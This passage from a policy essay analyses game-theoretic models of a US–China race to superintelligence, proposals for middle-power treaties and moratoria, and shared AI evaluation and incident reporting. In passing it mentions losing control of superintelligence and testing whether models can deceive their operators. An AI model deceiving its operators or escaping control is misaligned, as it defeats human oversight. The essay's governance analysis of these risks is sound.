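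Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* exceeds 1/9. With these payoffs, a state could rely on quite poor inspections.

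But another example in the same paper requires far more trust. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds, and it would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident that China would not build. The required confidence differs so much because racing alone is nearly worthless in the first example and usually turns out well in the second.

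The payoffs also depend on beliefs about control. A president who was sure of controlling superintelligence, and not worried about concentrating so much power, might value winning alone at more than 10. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races regardless of what the other does.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put this boundary into a formula. The first country to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either rushes, both bear a cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country facing one that rushes has a probability *x* of finishing first. Rushing against a careful rival therefore brings an expected gain of

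(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If the gain from rushing exceeds the danger cost *c*, both countries rush. If it is less than *c*, careful development by both is stable, but so is mutual rushing, so the countries still have to trust each other. For example, if *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain from rushing is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The countries would race if the danger cost were 10, but they could reach an agreement if it were 25.

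The model also shows how timelines matter. Let *h* be the chance that AGI arrives in any given year, and suppose that each country keeps to one course until it does. Let *d* be the extra yearly return, before AGI, from being careful rather than rushing while the rival is careful. Mutual care is stable if

(*h*/(1 − *h*)) × (16 − *c*) < *d*.

If the danger is valued at 10 and being careful returns 2 a year, the agreement holds only if *h* is below 25%, so shorter timelines would break it. If the danger is instead valued at 25 and rushing brings the extra 2 a year, the agreement holds only if *h* is above about 18%. Shorter timelines then make restraint worthwhile, because the danger is close enough to outweigh the yearly gain from rushing. Abraham and colleagues list distant AGI among the conditions that help cooperation, but it helps only when the prize for winning outweighs the danger.

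*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, from May 2026, asks how bad losing control must seem before states accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of its seven contributors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The model gives a safe victory a value of 1 and measures the cost of losing control, *C*, against it. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. A state will pause if its rival also pauses when

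*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*))*R* − 1.

*W* is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), *σ* is technological uncertainty, and *R* is the rival's chance of winning if both choose the same policy. For two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race with *σ* at 0.2, the threshold is 0.76. A second formula gives the point at which a state would pause even while its rival raced, which is 2.16 in this case.

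| Cost of losing control, relative to a safe victory | What the two equal states do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.76 | Both race |
| Between 0.76 and 2.16 | Both pause if they trust each other; otherwise both race |
| Above 2.16 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.23 and 1.22. A promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier to accept, if both sides believed it.

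An uneven race is harder to stop. If the leader would have a 73% chance of winning, it pauses once *C* exceeds 0.70, regardless of what its rival does, but the rival pauses only once *C* exceeds 1.57. Between those values, the leader pauses while the rival tries to overtake it, so the leader's fear of AI is not enough for an agreement.

In the model, both states share the same estimate of *C*, and differing beliefs are left for later work, but the thresholds can be applied to each state's own estimate. In the equal race, disagreement blocks a pause only when at least one government's estimate falls below 0.76. If one government puts *C* at 0.9 and the other at 2, both can still accept a pause. Two governments that both put it at 0.5 would race despite agreeing.

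These results depend on a simple model with two players, two policies and no elections, but they still show that diverging expectations need not prevent agreement. Governments with different forecasts can agree if each one's forecast makes the agreement worth signing.

### Could middle powers go first?

If the superpowers will not stop dangerous AI research, other governments might try to make them. The campaign group ControlAI and the AI safety company Conjecture have proposed a treaty that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop importing their AI services. A country that continued such research outside an inspection system would face escalating penalties, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent attack and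 claim a right of self-defence.

The treaty would take effect once its members represented at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population, so no small group would have to confront Washington alone. Each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying outside, and if enough joined, each superpower might come to prefer membership to isolation. The plan has to succeed early, because a superpower that thought it was close to victory might accept enormous economic losses to win.

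Leicht thinks the paper is honest about how much pressure its plan would need, and considers the plan infeasible because it needs so much. Governments could not back out gradually, and any member could gain a lot by defecting. If a dozen countries stopped buying American AI, Washington could offer one of them cheap models and new data centres to leave the group, and the others would then give up just as much with less leverage. The plan would also require governments to use scarce bargaining power on a global goal when voters expect them to pursue national ones.

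Diverging expectations are a serious obstacle to the coalition. Recruiting India, which has more than a sixth of the world's population, would be the easiest way to reach the population threshold, but India expects the technology to be useful and wants chips and investment for it. A government would accept a trade war with both superpowers only if it were very alarmed and confident that its partners were equally alarmed. A single calm government with a large market could therefore weaken the whole coalition.

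Leicht would rather have AI safety advocates help middle powers defend themselves against AI-enabled crime and terrorism, and avoid mass job losses. Governments could adopt these measures for national reasons, without having to persuade Washington or Beijing. But better cyber defences would not protect a country from an uncontrollable superintelligence, so Leicht's plan replaces the campaigners' goal with a more achievable one.

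Chatham House has suggested less confrontational cooperation. *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) observes that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and urges Britain to help. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (August 2026) recommended "coalitions of the willing" on different issues, including during the G20 presidency. Brookings adds that middle powers tend to fall back on Washington-led frameworks when they have not built their own.

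SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder* recounts how G20 members recently adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite an American boycott. Whether agreement without the United States would be enough for AI depends on the issue. Middle powers could agree on tests that a model must pass before their governments buy it, and foreign developers would have a commercial reason to comply. But middle powers cannot limit frontier training by agreement among themselves, because hardly any of it happens in their countries. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, concludes that Britain needs both the United States and China on board for efforts to control increasingly powerful AI.

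### Policies that do not depend on a date

In a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers directed and checked, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Governments benefit from in-house technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress and forums for international coordination whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if timelines are short, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if they are long.

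Policies differ in how much harm they do if a government's forecast is wrong. If a government builds a testing laboratory in 2027 and AGI does not arrive until 2050, the laboratory can still check medical software and find security flaws in the meantime. If the government also bans large training runs in 2027, it may give up two decades of better products for protection it did not yet need. But if dangerous AI arrives in 2028, a testing laboratory with no power to stop a release may be little help.

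Evaluation can therefore attract governments in both camps. An alarmed government wants to know whether a model can deceive its operators or help someone build a weapon. A government that expects an ordinary technology still needs to know whether a model will leak tax records or give farmers bad advice. They can share staff, methods and secure facilities without running the same tests or agreeing on a forecast.

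Even some people in rival countries support this. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin and colleagues, without prompting, that they would favour an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. The clearest practical proposal was for countries to keep their own laws but recognise one another's tests and share definitions of an AI incident, a reporting format and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. The precedent was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, through which the American and Soviet navies reduced the risk of dangerous encounters while remaining adversaries.

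Incident reporting has similarly broad appeal. A hospital buying an AI system and an official worried about runaway agents both benefit from learning that the same model failed elsewhere. A common reporting format also costs little and leaves the balance of power almost unchanged, so it does not require the trust that a halt would.

Such cooperation could still fail. A detailed test may reveal how a military system works, and companies may hide embarrassing incidents. Governments also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Chinese officials might want a shared test to penalise politically sensitive answers, which Western governments would regard as censorship. A narrow agreement on cyberattacks and biological weapons would avoid some of these disputes, but it would leave out much of what worries Burnham.

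A limit on training appeals to far fewer governments. Those that expect AI to be an ordinary technology would see a limit as giving up growth for no benefit, and those that expect to win a decisive race would see it as giving up victory. Most of its support would have to come from governments that expect very powerful AI, doubt that anyone can control it and trust their rivals to stop as well. A government can expect very powerful AI without holding the other two beliefs, so there might be no limit even if every government agreed that superintelligence was near.

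Inspectors would also struggle to enforce an agreement restricting superintelligence projects. Katzke and Futerman accept that general AI arms control is unlikely to work, because civilian and military systems are hard to tell apart and both will be everywhere. They expect a superintelligence project to be easier to identify, since it would need enormous data centres and nobody would yet depend on its product. But companies also use enormous data centres to train commercial models that their customers are waiting for. An inspector could see that a training run was large, but not whether it would produce a better office assistant or something much more dangerous.

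Evaluation could give governments the same evidence when they decide what to do about a model that fails a serious test, but it would not remove their disagreement about limits. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, and most experts in the CFR survey likewise expected a serious accident to help. But governments' response would depend on whom they blamed, as it did in RAND's exercise, so a crisis would be more likely to bring them together if they already had a trusted way to establish what had happened.
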